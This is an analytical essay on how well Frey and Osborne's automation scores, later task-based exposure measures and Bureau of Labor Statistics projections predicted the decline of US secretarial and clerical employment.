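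The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours automation, ran a simpler check over a longer period, comparing the scores with employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. ITIF's *Oops* reports a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker job growth, so the scores account for about 7 per cent of the differences in job growth between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, scored 0.99 and labelled 1 by the workshop group, grew by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest risk score, shrank by 8.9 per cent.

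ITIF wrongly called underwriters the highest-risk occupation, when Frey and Osborne's appendix ranks telemarketers highest, and it misread the 47 per cent as a forecast of jobs that technology would eliminate within 20 years. Its two exceptions also prove little about 702 occupations. The correlation is more useful, but it probably makes the scores look better than they are, because ITIF did not account for routine work. Coelli and Borland had already found that routine work explains most of the relationship.

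### What Frey and Osborne said they were claiming

Frey and Osborne respond that they never forecast employment. They say so several times in the 2013 paper: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They listed factors they had left out, including wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance, and technology that takes over part of a job and frees the worker for other tasks. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and only the substitution of computers for people, so they did not account for growth in demand. They gave the timescale as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", so the window could run to about 2033.

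Osborne and Frey wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their "study wasn't even a prediction." They were defending their 47 per cent estimate against lower ones, including the 9 per cent of Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, and said that their paper had contained no timeline. They compared their figure with the decline of farm work, which occupied over 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now occupies less than 2 per cent. That decline took most of a century, so it is a poor precedent for change within a decade or two.

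The disclaimers are real, and they dispose of the crude complaint that 47 per cent of jobs have not vanished. They do not cover everything in the paper. In discussing the spread of scores, Frey and Osborne wrote that "the probability axis can be seen as a rough timeline" and that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They described two waves of automation with a plateau between them, and placed "the bulk of office and administrative support workers" in the first wave. That is a claim about order and, loosely, about dates. (Coelli and Borland think that the two waves are an artefact. A classifier of this type, trained on a roughly even split of 1s and 0s, will push most scores towards the two ends.)

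Employment shares are the fairest test of that claim. Between 2012 and 2025, the shares of US jobs held by general secretaries, bookkeeping clerks and general office clerks fell by 25 to 31 per cent, or 2 to 3 per cent a year. If "the bulk" means more than half, those shares would have to fall by 4 to 5 per cent a year from 2025 to 2033 for the claim to hold. That would be a marked acceleration, but it is conceivable. General secretaries lost 3 per cent of their share in the latest year alone. BLS does not expect such a sharp decline. According to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), it projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, roughly 4 per cent of the group.

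The remark about "relatively soon" has been wrong about the pace so far, though it could still prove right in the next eight years. The remaining time doesn't explain the errors in the ranking. If the scores are a timeline, clerks scored at 0.98 should be losing jobs before clerks scored at 0.86, but that hasn't happened among secretaries. Customer service representatives, rated a medium risk at 0.55, lost jobs nearly twice as fast as general secretaries in the latest year.

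In 2018 Osborne and Frey preferred to drop the timeline, which makes the probabilities nearly impossible to contradict. The 2013 paper concedes that nobody can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable until somebody has automated it "at some indeterminate point in the future". Without a timeline, the 0.98 for bookkeepers reflects only what a group of engineers thought of the job description.

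### The 2023 reappraisal

In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Frey and Osborne wrote in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, an article for the *Brown Journal of World Affairs*, that they had partly underestimated what computers would soon be able to do. They thought language models had weakened two of the three bottlenecks, because AI could now handle many social exchanges that take place on a screen or over the telephone, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They thought the bottleneck in physical work still held. Their new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too.

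The revision only partly matches the 2013 scores. Frey and Osborne now expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to "vanish". Telemarketers had topped the 2013 list, but travel agents had scored about 0.10, among the safer third of occupations. Customer service representatives, the nearest match in the appendix to call-centre operators, had been in the middle. Frey and Osborne now saw in-person contact and long-standing relationships as the main protection against automation. That would give a reason to distinguish a secretary at a clinic's front desk from one who prepares documents for a law firm, which the 2013 scores failed to do, but it is an explanation found after the event.

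In the article, Frey and Osborne expected generative AI to make content work easier and more competitive, putting pressure on the pay of established workers, but they did not foresee widespread job displacement. They compared it to Uber, whose arrival in a city cut drivers' hourly earnings by about 10 per cent without reducing the number of drivers. They were cautious partly because they thought language models might already be near their upper limit, which later models have proved wrong.

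Frey and Osborne gave no new probabilities, and the article does not discuss secretaries, bookkeepers or data-entry keyers. The 2013 figures are still the only ones they have published for those occupations.

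## Did studies of tasks rather than whole jobs forecast better?

Studies of tasks forecast only slightly better than studies of whole jobs, and hardly better for clerks. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups of researchers replaced Frey and Osborne's estimates for whole occupations with measures based on the tasks or abilities each job involves. The best-known of these studies lowered the estimated share of US jobs at high risk from 47 per cent to about 10. A lower total does not show which jobs will go first, however, and when researchers compared the new scores with later employment, the scores' ranking of occupations matched it only loosely.

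### How 47 per cent became 9

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, not occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. They therefore scored individual workers. Their data came from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, asks people what they do at work. They worked in four steps:

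1. They took the American workers in the survey and looked up Frey and Osborne's probability for each one's occupation. The survey gave only broad occupation codes, so they made several copies of each worker, one for every probability that fell under the worker's code.
2. They fitted an equation that predicts the probability from what the worker reported. Most of the predictors were tasks, but they also included education, income, sex, industry and the size of the firm.
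3. They compared the prediction with the probability on each copy, gave more weight to the copies that came closest, and fitted the equation again. They repeated this until the weights stopped changing.
4. They counted the workers with a predicted probability of at least 0.7, and applied the same equation to workers in 20 other countries.

The weight in the third step, for copy $j$ of worker $i$, is

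$$w_{ij} = \frac{f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ij})}{\sum_k f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ik})}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the worker's predicted probability, $y_{ij}$ is the probability on the copy, and $f$ is the normal bell curve.

The estimated share of jobs at high risk was 9 per cent both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, with 6 per cent in Korea and 12 per cent in Austria. Frey and Osborne's scores had clustered near 0 and 1, while the new scores were closer to the middle. Jobs that involve cooperating with colleagues or influencing people scored lower, and jobs with a lot of selling, exchanging information or working with the fingers scored higher.

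Only part of the drop from 47 to 9 per cent comes from looking at tasks. In a later version, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage found in a like-for-like comparison that the share of jobs at risk fell from 38 to 9 per cent when they allowed for differences in tasks within occupations.

Arntz and colleagues use bookkeeping clerks, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 0.98, as their example of clerks. In a separate US survey with detailed occupation codes, they found that only 24 per cent of these clerks do neither group work nor face-to-face work. The other 76 per cent do at least one of these, which software could not easily take over.

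Bookkeepers are unlikely to vanish if part of their work cannot be automated, but there could still be far fewer of them. Suppose five bookkeepers each spend four days a week posting figures and one day with colleagues and customers. If software takes over the posting, the remaining five days of work make one full-time job, so four of the bookkeepers may lose their jobs even though all five did work that machines could not do. Arntz and colleagues expected few overall losses because workers usually adjust by moving to other tasks and lower costs can raise demand. Both points are reasonable, but an automatability score does not measure what firms do after automation.

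### Whether tasks explain the drop

Coelli and Borland, who ran the test of Frey and Osborne's scores, doubted that differences between workers in the same job explained much of the 9 per cent estimate. They blamed the data, because PIAAC sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and the equation therefore cannot pick up differences in risk between occupations within a group. They added that the survey's list of tasks does not separate routine jobs well from non-routine manual ones.

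In an invented example, a broad group contains two occupations of equal size, with scores of 0.95 and 0.35, whose members give similar answers about their tasks. The equation therefore predicts something near the average, 0.65, for everybody. With a cut-off of 0.7, the whole-job method puts half the group at high risk and the new method puts nobody there, even though every worker within each occupation does exactly the same work. An equation that explains its target imperfectly always pulls predictions towards the middle, and with a fixed cut-off this makes the headline number much smaller.

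*Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) offers a partial check. It also used PIAAC and built on the 2013 expert judgements, but with more detailed occupations and variables closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. It estimated that 14 per cent of jobs across the OECD countries studied were at high risk, and that another 32 per cent had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 per cent. The high-risk share ranged from 6.5 per cent in Norway to 34.6 per cent in the Slovak Republic. For the United States it was 10 per cent, one point higher than Arntz and colleagues' estimate.

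If coarse occupation groups were the main cause of the low US figure, finer codes should have raised it by more than a point. This counts against Coelli and Borland's argument about the groups. Their criticism of the survey's task questions still applies, because Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same survey.

In their 2018 estimate, Nedelkoska and Quintini also ranked clerks lower for automation risk than Frey and Osborne had. Their highest-risk groups were food preparation assistants, skilled forestry and fishery workers, assemblers and machine operators. Three of the four clerical groups had only slightly above-average risk, and customer services clerks were below average.

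### Scores from patents and from abilities

Two other scores from this period measure AI more directly, without using the 2013 labels. Epoch AI describes how their creators built them.

In 2019, Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from patent texts and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores high if many patents describe tasks its workers do. He used different sets of patents to produce separate scores for AI, ordinary software and industrial robots.

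Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took benchmarks that track AI's progress in applications such as reading or image recognition, and linked each one to the human abilities that O*NET lists for every occupation. In the 2018 version they made the links themselves, with advice from computer science doctoral students. In the 2021 version they based the links on a survey of online workers.

Clerical work should score high on the second measure because so much of it is reading, comparing and writing. But managers and professionals rank higher on the AI scores than on the older measures, so clerks stand out less.

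Webb's software score is an odd fit for office work, even though clerks have been competing with software since the 1980s. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) found that the score is negatively correlated with an established measure of how much an occupation uses computers. Office jobs use computers heavily, so a high software score probably reflects automated machinery more than automated paperwork.

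The scores also correlate only weakly with one another. When Frank and colleagues compared them in pairs, one score explained on average 11 per cent of the variation in another (median 7 per cent). The closest pair was Webb's AI and software scores, at 49 per cent.

Some of the disagreement comes from when each score was made. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) broke 1,961 O*NET work activities into small steps and compared several scores on them. On Frey and Osborne's measure, physical work with tools is the most automatable kind and planning and design the least. The order is reversed on Felten's measure and on ratings made for language models. Across 618 occupations, Frey and Osborne's 2013 probability of automation falls as the share of language work rises, with a correlation of −0.40. Clerks are an exception, because their work is full of language but Frey and Osborne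 rated it highly automatable. Gao and Huang did not compare any of the scores with employment.

### Jobs rated high-risk in 2012, seven years later

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, took Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates of automation risk, which describe jobs as they were in 2012, and followed employment in 21 countries to 2019. Every country gained jobs, and countries with more risky jobs did not have slower employment growth. Within countries, employment grew by 6 per cent on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 per cent in the safer half. Job tenure also shortened more in the riskier occupations, by about one month over the seven years for every ten points of risk.

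The OECD's policy brief of the same name (2021) concluded that the estimates had been good predictors of employment growth by occupation. That conclusion is generous, because the lower-risk half of occupations consists largely of managers, professionals and technicians, whose jobs anyone in 2018 could have expected to grow faster than manual work without a new method. Within each half, the estimates ranked occupations poorly. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, at 50 per cent, but the second-fastest employment growth of all 38 occupation groups. Other clerical support workers ranked 15th for risk but had the steepest fall in employment, at 13.5 per cent.

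Two charts in the brief rank all 38 groups, one by estimated risk and the other by employment change. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.4, which is better than chance but leaves most of the order unexplained. The table below shows the results for the clerical groups. The examples in its second column come from the international classification of occupations, which PIAAC uses.

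| Clerical group | Examples | Rank by estimated risk (1 = highest) | Rank by employment change, 2012–19 (1 = largest fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clerical support workers | Filing clerks, mail sorters | 15 | 1 |
| Numerical and material recording clerks | Bookkeeping clerks, stock clerks | 16 | 9 |
| General and keyboard clerks | General secretaries, typists, data-entry clerks | 18 | 25 |
| Customer services clerks | Bank tellers, receptionists, call-centre staff | 22 | 18 |

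The estimates ranked these four groups almost correctly, swapping only one neighbouring pair, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. This is much better than the 0.2 for Frey and Osborne's probabilities across four kinds of secretary. The evidence is still thin, since one in six random orderings would do at least as well.

The estimates did worse at ranking clerks against other workers. The four clerical groups ranked, on average, about 18th for risk and about 13th for decline. The method rated assemblers and labourers as far more at risk than bookkeepers or filing clerks, but both manual groups gained jobs faster than the groups that include bookkeepers and filing clerks.

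Surprisingly, employment of general and keyboard clerks grew slightly faster than the 12 per cent average for all occupations, while American secretaries and office clerks were losing jobs. This is probably partly because the average gives every country equal weight, so a jump in a small occupation in a small country counts as much as a fall in the United States. Weighting each occupation by its size cuts average growth across the 21 countries from 12 to 8.4 per cent. The international classification also puts executive, legal and medical secretaries in a separate group, business and administration associate professionals, which ranked 26th for risk but had the eighth-weakest growth. Whatever the explanation, the decline in US clerical jobs can't be assumed to hold for other rich countries.

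### Whether the scores predict unemployment

Frank and colleagues noted that BLS, the OECD and the Brookings Institution had applied exposure scores to employment data and found no significant fall in employment in highly exposed occupations. Employment can hold steady while individual workers lose their jobs, for example if employers replace them with people who have different skills. So the researchers collected monthly counts of unemployment benefit recipients, sorted by last occupation, from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020. They divided each count by the number of employed and unemployed people in that occupation and state, and called the result unemployment risk.

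They then asked how much of the variation in unemployment risk, across about 140,000 combinations of occupation, state and month, each score explained.

| What the equation includes | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 0.1% |
| Computer use | 1.3% |
| Share of workers with a bachelor's degree | 1.8% |
| Arntz and colleagues' score | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
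| Controls only (skills, education, state, year, month) | 57.4% |
| Controls and all the scores | 75.5% |

The task-based score did far better than the whole-job score from which Arntz and colleagues derived it, and better than every other single score. This is the best evidence that studying tasks improved forecasts. Some of the gain may instead come from income and education, which Arntz and colleagues' equation also includes, since low-paid workers with little schooling lose their jobs more often for many reasons. However, the score was still positively linked to unemployment risk after Frank and colleagues controlled for education and skills.

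Frank and colleagues concluded that no single score is reliable but that together the scores capture a real effect of technology. Adding all of them to the controls raised the explained share by 18 percentage points, and the improvement held up on data left out of the fitting. That gain should be discounted somewhat, because the unemployment data distinguish only the 22 or so major occupation groups. A dozen scores that differ between groups can together nearly identify each group, which would improve the fit whatever the scores measured. Frank and colleagues also used all the scores for all the years, including one for language models that did not exist until after 2020, so although the combination describes the decade well, nobody could have used it as a forecast in 2010.

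How well each score predicted unemployment also varied by place and time. Webb's scores predicted unemployment risk best in California. Among sales workers, an index of routine cognitive work was associated with lower unemployment risk, while a score for suitability for machine learning was associated with higher risk. Computer use became a better predictor until 2016, then weakened. By 2020 it was associated with lower unemployment, possibly because people who worked on computers could work from home during the pandemic.

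Unemployment is a poor measure of the decline in clerical work, because much of that decline can happen through retirement, and people who retire do not claim unemployment benefits. An exposure score could therefore predict the decline perfectly and still not predict unemployment. In the equation with all the scores and controls, occupations with more routine cognitive work, the category that includes office jobs, had lower unemployment risk.

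### Against the routine-task measure

The 2003 categories cannot rank clerks against one another, because nearly all clerks fall into the routine cognitive category and get the same score. But they correctly separated out a group that would do worse than the rest. In Coelli and Borland's test, the routine cognitive category barely grew, while the other three grew by more than a tenth. The OECD estimates put clerks near the middle of the ranking, which implied a much smaller gap. The two results cover different countries, so the comparison is rough, but the 2003 categories better predicted whether clerks would do worse than other workers.

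Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, also preferred the older measure of exposure to automation, based on the routine content of workers' occupations, when they studied 23 million records from US federal job-training programmes for 2017 to 2023. They chose it partly because they thought AI had barely affected the labour market before 2023. That reason is a judgement about the period, not a test of the two measures against each other.

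The task studies offer little evidence on which clerks would lose out. The OECD test cannot show whether the method distinguishes secretaries, typists and data-entry clerks, because the international classification puts them all in the same broad group. Webb's score and the one by Felten, Raj and Seamans cover each detailed occupation, but Frank and colleagues used unemployment data that group all office and administrative workers as a single occupation. Coelli and Borland tested the finer routine-task index across the whole economy, not within clerical work.

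## Did official government projections foresee the decline?

Unlike automation and exposure scores, projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) include dates and job counts, so they can be checked against employment data. The early projections were badly wrong about the largest clerical occupations. In December 2013, BLS projected that the number of general secretaries would grow by 307,800 by 2022, but it fell by about 340,000. BLS did foresee the decline in data-entry keyers and, from the next edition, in bookkeeping clerks. But in the two most recent editions it has evaluated, it overestimated office work's share of US jobs.

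### From the whole economy to one occupation

BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to occupations. The basic method has changed little since the late 1970s, according to BLS's handbook. It has five main steps:

1. BLS projects the labour force from the size and age of the population and the share of each age group that works or looks for work.
2. A model of the whole economy turns the labour force into a projection of GDP. BLS assumes that the target year will have full employment.
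3. BLS divides GDP among types of spending, such as exports and consumers' purchases, and works out how much each industry must produce to supply them.
4. It estimates how many workers each industry will need for that output.
5. It divides each industry's workers among occupations according to the industry's staffing pattern, which is the share of its jobs that each occupation holds.

Two things can therefore change an occupation's employment in an industry: the size of the industry and the occupation's share of it. With $E_i$ for the industry's jobs, $s_{o,i}$ for the occupation's share of them, and a prime for the target year,

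$$\frac{E'_{o,i}}{E_{o,i}} = \frac{E'_i}{E_i} \times \frac{s'_{o,i}}{s_{o,i}}$$

Richards and Terkanian, the BLS economists who presented the 2012–22 projections, expected jobs in legal services to grow by 7.9 per cent. They also expected paralegals to take over duties from other legal support staff, raising paralegals' share of the industry's jobs from 17.7 to 19.9 per cent. Together, these projections imply 21 per cent growth in the number of paralegals in the industry (1.079 × 19.9/17.7 = 1.21).

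Analysts use their judgement to project the shares. They look at how each share has moved in the past and consider whether new technology, outsourcing or a reorganisation of work will change it. BLS now publishes their reasons for each occupation. If they leave clerks' shares unchanged, the projected number of clerks grows with the industries that employ them. BLS's views on office software therefore affect the projection mostly in this last step.

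### The jobs that did not come back

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment projections by occupational group, 2010–2020* (2012) projected that office and administrative support would add more jobs than any other occupational group. The group had 22.6 million jobs in 2010 and was projected to gain 2.3 million more by 2020, a rise of 10.3 per cent. BLS explained that most of the increase would be a recovery of jobs lost in the recession. Its projections assume full employment, so one that starts in a slump has to add back millions of jobs, and it adds them in the old occupational proportions unless analysts change the staffing patterns.

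The economy recovered, but the office jobs did not return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by occupation* projected 163.5 million total jobs for 2020, and the country already had 162.8 million in 2019. BLS had also projected about 24.9 million office jobs for 2020, but the employer survey counted 21.8 million in May 2018. The survey leaves out the self-employed, but they account for only a small part of the gap.

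BLS did not score this edition because of the pandemic, but Atalay (2020), an outside economist, did so in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, using 2019 as the end year. He compared the projected change in each occupation's share of the workforce with the actual change. The projections explained 25.6 per cent of the variation between occupations, up from 16.3 per cent for the 2000–10 edition. BLS expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7 per cent, but it fell by almost half. Atalay treated all secretaries as one occupation, so his test does not show whether BLS could tell the growing kind from the shrinking ones.

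The 2012–22 edition gives figures for each kind of clerk. BLS published a 2022 count for medical secretaries. For the others, the last two columns are estimates that assume the same percentage change each year between the 2012 and 2025 counts (2024 for executive secretaries).

| Occupation (thousands of jobs) | 2012 | BLS projection for 2022 | Projected change | Approximate count in 2022 | Approximate change |
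|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2,983.5 | 3,167.6 | +6.2% | 2,680 | −10% |
| General secretaries | 2,324.4 | 2,632.3 | +13.2% | 1,980 | −15% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,799.8 | 2,004.5 | +11.4% | 1,590 | −12% |
| Executive secretaries | 873.9 | 863.4 | −1.2% | 550 | −37% |
| Medical secretaries | 525.6 | 714.9 | +36.0% | 697 | +33% |
| Data-entry keyers | 220.3 | 166.1 | −24.6% | 150 | −33% |
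| Word processors and typists | 104.4 | 78.2 | −25.1% | 50 | −52% |

BLS was right about the direction for four of the seven occupations and wrong about the three largest. For those three it projected about 1.5 million more jobs than existed in 2022. The figure for executive secretaries is the least reliable because administrative assistants were reclassified, but BLS was also wrong about executive and general secretaries combined. It projected 9 per cent growth by 2022, and by 2024 the two occupations had lost 23 per cent of their jobs.

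The successful projections were for the smaller occupations. The one for medical secretaries was less than 3 per cent too high. For data-entry keyers, BLS projected 166,100, against an estimated 150,000. That was closer than extending the earlier trend would have come. In the employer survey, their number fell by almost 6 per cent a year between 2003 and 2011, and ten more years at that rate would have left about 120,000.

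### What BLS assumed about secretaries

Total employment does not explain the errors. The economy added more jobs than BLS expected between 2012 and 2022, with growth of 13.2 per cent against a projected 10.8, which by itself should have made the clerical projections too low. The mistake was in how large a share of those jobs BLS gave to clerks. For general secretaries, the projection implies these shares:

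$$\frac{2{,}324.4}{145{,}355.8} = 1.60\% \text{ in 2012}, \qquad \frac{2{,}632.3}{160{,}983.7} = 1.64\% \text{ in 2022}$$

BLS thus expected employment of secretaries to grow slightly faster than total employment, so it projected no net displacement by software. Analysts may have allowed for displacement in some industries, but they expected growth elsewhere to more than offset it. Secretaries' actual share of employment in 2022 was about 1.2 per cent. The constant-share baseline would have missed this by 0.39 percentage points, and BLS missed it by 0.43. BLS's projection for bookkeeping clerks was also slightly worse than the baseline. For data-entry keyers, whose share analysts did expect to fall, BLS's error was about a fifth of the baseline's.

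Unlike the BLS projections, Britain's official projections for the same decade showed administrative and secretarial employment falling. *Working Futures 2012–2022* was prepared for a public skills agency by researchers at the University of Warwick and the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics. Its method, like BLS's, went from the whole economy to industries and then to occupations, but it relied more on extending past trends in each occupation's share of an industry. This approach automatically carries forward the long decline in clerical shares, whereas BLS's depends on analysts deciding that the decline will continue.

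### The change of mind about bookkeepers

Two years later, BLS moved bookkeeping clerks from the list of occupations it expected to gain the most jobs to the top of the list it expected to lose the most. The 2012–22 edition projected a gain of 204,600 jobs, and the 2014–24 edition projected a loss of 148,700. BLS now expected technology to take over some of the work of office staff. It gave the example of file clerks, who have less paper to file when companies store documents electronically. The number of bookkeeping jobs had also fallen by about 40,000 between 2012 and 2014, while the 2012–22 edition had implied a gain of about 40,000 over those two years.

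The next table compares the 2014–24 projections with the outcome. The 2024 count for bookkeeping clerks is estimated by the same method as before, and the 2014 count for medical secretaries is calculated from the projected growth.

| Occupation (thousands of jobs) | 2014 | BLS projection for 2024 | Projected change | Count in 2024 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,760.3 | 1,611.5 | −8.4% | about 1,550 | −12% |
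| Executive secretaries | 776.6 | 732.0 | −5.7% | 502.8 | −35% |
| Medical secretaries | about 528 | about 636 | +20.5% | 850.0 | +61% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,581.8 | 2,834.8 | +9.8% | 2,814.0 | +9% |

BLS correctly projected the direction of change for all four occupations. Its projection was about 4 per cent too high for bookkeeping clerks and less than 1 per cent too high for customer service representatives, but it got the size of the change badly wrong for the two kinds of secretary. As with executive secretaries, BLS underestimated the fall in the number of bank tellers. It expected 480,500 of them in 2024, a fall of 8 per cent, and counted 339,200 in 2025.

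Misjudged healthcare growth does not explain the error for medical secretaries, because the projection for jobs in health care and social assistance was only 3 per cent too low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation*. The remaining explanations are a rise in the number of secretaries per healthcare job, or reclassification. Reclassification since 2022 cannot be the whole explanation, because the count for that year, before the suspicious jump of the last few years, was already above the projection for 2024.

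Financial activities and professional and business services, which employ many clerks, each ended the decade with about 8 per cent more jobs than BLS had projected. Weaker growth than projected in these industries therefore can't explain why the other clerical jobs declined more than BLS expected.

### How BLS scores itself

The table sets BLS's errors in employment share for the whole office and administrative support group beside those of the constant-share baseline.

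| Edition | BLS error (percentage points) | Constant-share error (percentage points) | How much smaller BLS's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, 2002–12 | 2.59 | 2.75 | 6% |
| BLS, 2004–14 | 2.84 | 3.20 | 11% |
| BLS, 2006–16 | 3.32 | 3.40 | 2% |
| 2008–18 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 10% |
| BLS, 2012–22 | 1.13 | 1.58 | 28% |
| BLS, 2014–24 | 1.44 | 2.07 | 30% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) beat the baseline every time, and by a wider margin in the two latest editions. Total employment grew by 6.7 per cent in 2008–18, against a projected 10.1. BLS blamed the slow recovery for that error, but the recovery cannot explain an error in shares of 2.76 points. Comparisons within a row are fairer than comparisons between rows, because the older evaluations left out about a tenth of occupations after a change of codes.

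Beating this baseline is a modest achievement because office work has long been in decline. The 30 per cent reduction means that BLS foresaw less than a third of the fall in office work's share of jobs between 2014 and 2024.

Extending the 2010–14 trend would probably have given a much better forecast than the BLS projection. Office work fell from 15.8 per cent of US jobs in 2010 to 15.1 per cent in 2014, or 0.17 points a year. Ten more years at that pace would have brought the share to 13.4 per cent, about 0.4 points above the actual figure. The BLS projection was 1.44 points too high. The trend covers only four years, though, and the recovery of construction and other badly hit industries also pushed the office share down in that period, so its accuracy may be partly luck.

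### How many office jobs were there in 2024?

BLS's evaluation gives errors but not the number of office jobs it used for 2024. The number can be worked out from the published figures, and it shows that the group shrank when BLS had projected growth:

1. The group had 22,766,100 of 150,539,900 jobs in 2014, or 15.12 per cent. The constant-share baseline forecasts the same share for 2024.
2. BLS projected 23,232,600 of 160,328,800 jobs for 2024, or 14.49 per cent.
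3. If both forecasts were too high, the actual share was 15.12 − 2.07 = 13.05 per cent by the baseline's error, and 14.49 − 1.44 = 13.05 per cent by BLS's. The two answers agree. (If both forecasts had been too low, the answers would be 17.19 and 15.93, which cannot both be right.)
4. The country had 169,956,100 jobs in 2024, and 13.05 per cent of that is about 22.2 million.

Office jobs fell by about 2.6 per cent over the decade, whereas BLS had projected growth of 2.0 per cent. The projection was about a million jobs too high, and the error would have been larger if BLS had not also underestimated total employment by almost 10 million jobs. Applying its projected office share to the actual total gives 24.6 million office jobs, 2.4 million too many.

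The 22.2 million figure is much higher than the 19.3 million office jobs in BLS's published table for 2024. Most of the difference is probably warehouse order fillers, who were still in the office group under the codes used in 2014. Online shopping has increased the demand for warehouse work, so the 2.6 per cent fall very likely understates the decline among people who work in offices.

The same calculation is less exact for 2012–22, because the two published errors give actual shares of 13.9 and 13.8 per cent when they should give the same share. The one-to-one matching of old and new codes probably explains the difference. Either share implies about 22.7 million office jobs in 2022, roughly 1 per cent more than in 2012. The projected rise was 6.8 per cent.

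### From growth to decline

BLS's projections for office work fell steadily, from growth of 10.3 per cent to a decline of 4.0 per cent. Part of this drop reflects lower projections for total employment, which fell mostly because an ageing population slows the growth of the labour force. The fourth column removes that effect by showing what each edition implied about office work's share of all jobs.

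| Edition | Projected change in office jobs | Projected change in all jobs | Implied change in office share | Actual change in office share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–20 | +10.3% | +14.3% | −3.5% | not scored |
| 2012–22 | +6.8% | +10.8% | −3.5% | about −10% |
| 2014–24 | +2.0% | +6.5% | −4.2% | −14% |
| 2024–34 | −3.9% | +3.1% | −6.8% | |
| 2025–35 | −4.0% | +3.5% | −7.2% | |

BLS's outlook for office work as a whole hardly changed over the first three editions, although its outlook for bookkeeping clerks did. The two latest editions are more pessimistic, but even they project that office work's share of employment will fall only about half as fast as it did between 2014 and 2024.

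An edition between these, for 2019–29, projected that secretaries as a whole would lose at least a tenth of their share of the workforce, according to Atalay. Their share had fallen by roughly 8 per cent by 2024, halfway through the period, so that projection will probably also prove too optimistic.

The 2024–34 projections went out of date unusually fast. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of general secretaries would fall by 30,800, or 1.6 per cent, to about 1,913,000 in 2034. By 2025 the number was 1,889,800, so the occupation had lost more jobs in one year than BLS expected in ten. Employment of customer service representatives was within 6,000 jobs of its projected 2034 level after one year. BLS projected 885,300 medical secretaries for 2034, but the employer survey already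 counted 961,610 in May 2025.

In the 2025–35 edition, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026, the projected loss for general secretaries rose to 6.0 per cent. According to the bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, word processors and typists have the steepest projected fall of any occupation in the country, followed by three other office jobs: telephone operators, switchboard operators and data-entry keyers. Payroll clerks and file clerks are each projected to lose about 16 per cent. But the projected declines for the main clerical occupations are all smaller than they would be if recent trends continued.

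| Occupation | Change over ten years at the 2012–25 rate | Bureau of Labor Statistics projection, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | −10% | −6.0% |
| General secretaries | −15% | −6.0% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | −12% | −5.6% |
| Data-entry keyers | −33% | −25.5% |
| Word processors and typists | −52% | −34.4% |

BLS expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent in the coming decade, after 10.9 per cent in the last, and this slower growth should make these declines steeper. For the projections to be right, something would have to slow the decline of clerical work while AI is spreading through offices. BLS's record suggests a simpler explanation, that its analysts cut clerical shares too cautiously.

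### How BLS allows for AI

BLS treats AI like any other technology, as Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain. Older technologies have already left their mark on the employment data from which BLS projects. For a new one, analysts change the staffing patterns only if they find clear evidence about its effect on jobs. Machovec and colleagues, who are BLS economists, defend this caution with two earlier cases:

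- **Photo-processing workers.** In the mid-2000s the data did not yet show a decline, but digital cameras were plainly replacing film. BLS adjusted its model and projected a fall of 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014.
- **Truck drivers.** In the 2010s many people expected self-driving lorries to replace drivers. BLS thought that regulation and safety concerns would delay them and made no adjustment. The number of drivers of heavy lorries grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

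BLS was right about the truck drivers. It was also right to expect fewer photo-processing workers, but their number fell 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800, almost three times the projected fall. Photo processing resembles clerical work more closely than truck driving does, because the replacement was already on sale and no regulator was blocking it. This suggests that BLS's caution helps it avoid false alarms but also leads it to underestimate real declines.

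Since ChatGPT's release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has looked for AI's effects more systematically. According to its slides, analysts chose which occupations to study using published exposure scores, first those of Felten, Raj and Seamans and then newer ones for language models. They then researched whether AI would make workers more productive, replace them or increase demand for them, and adjusted the staffing patterns conservatively. The exposure scores do not directly change the projected number of jobs.

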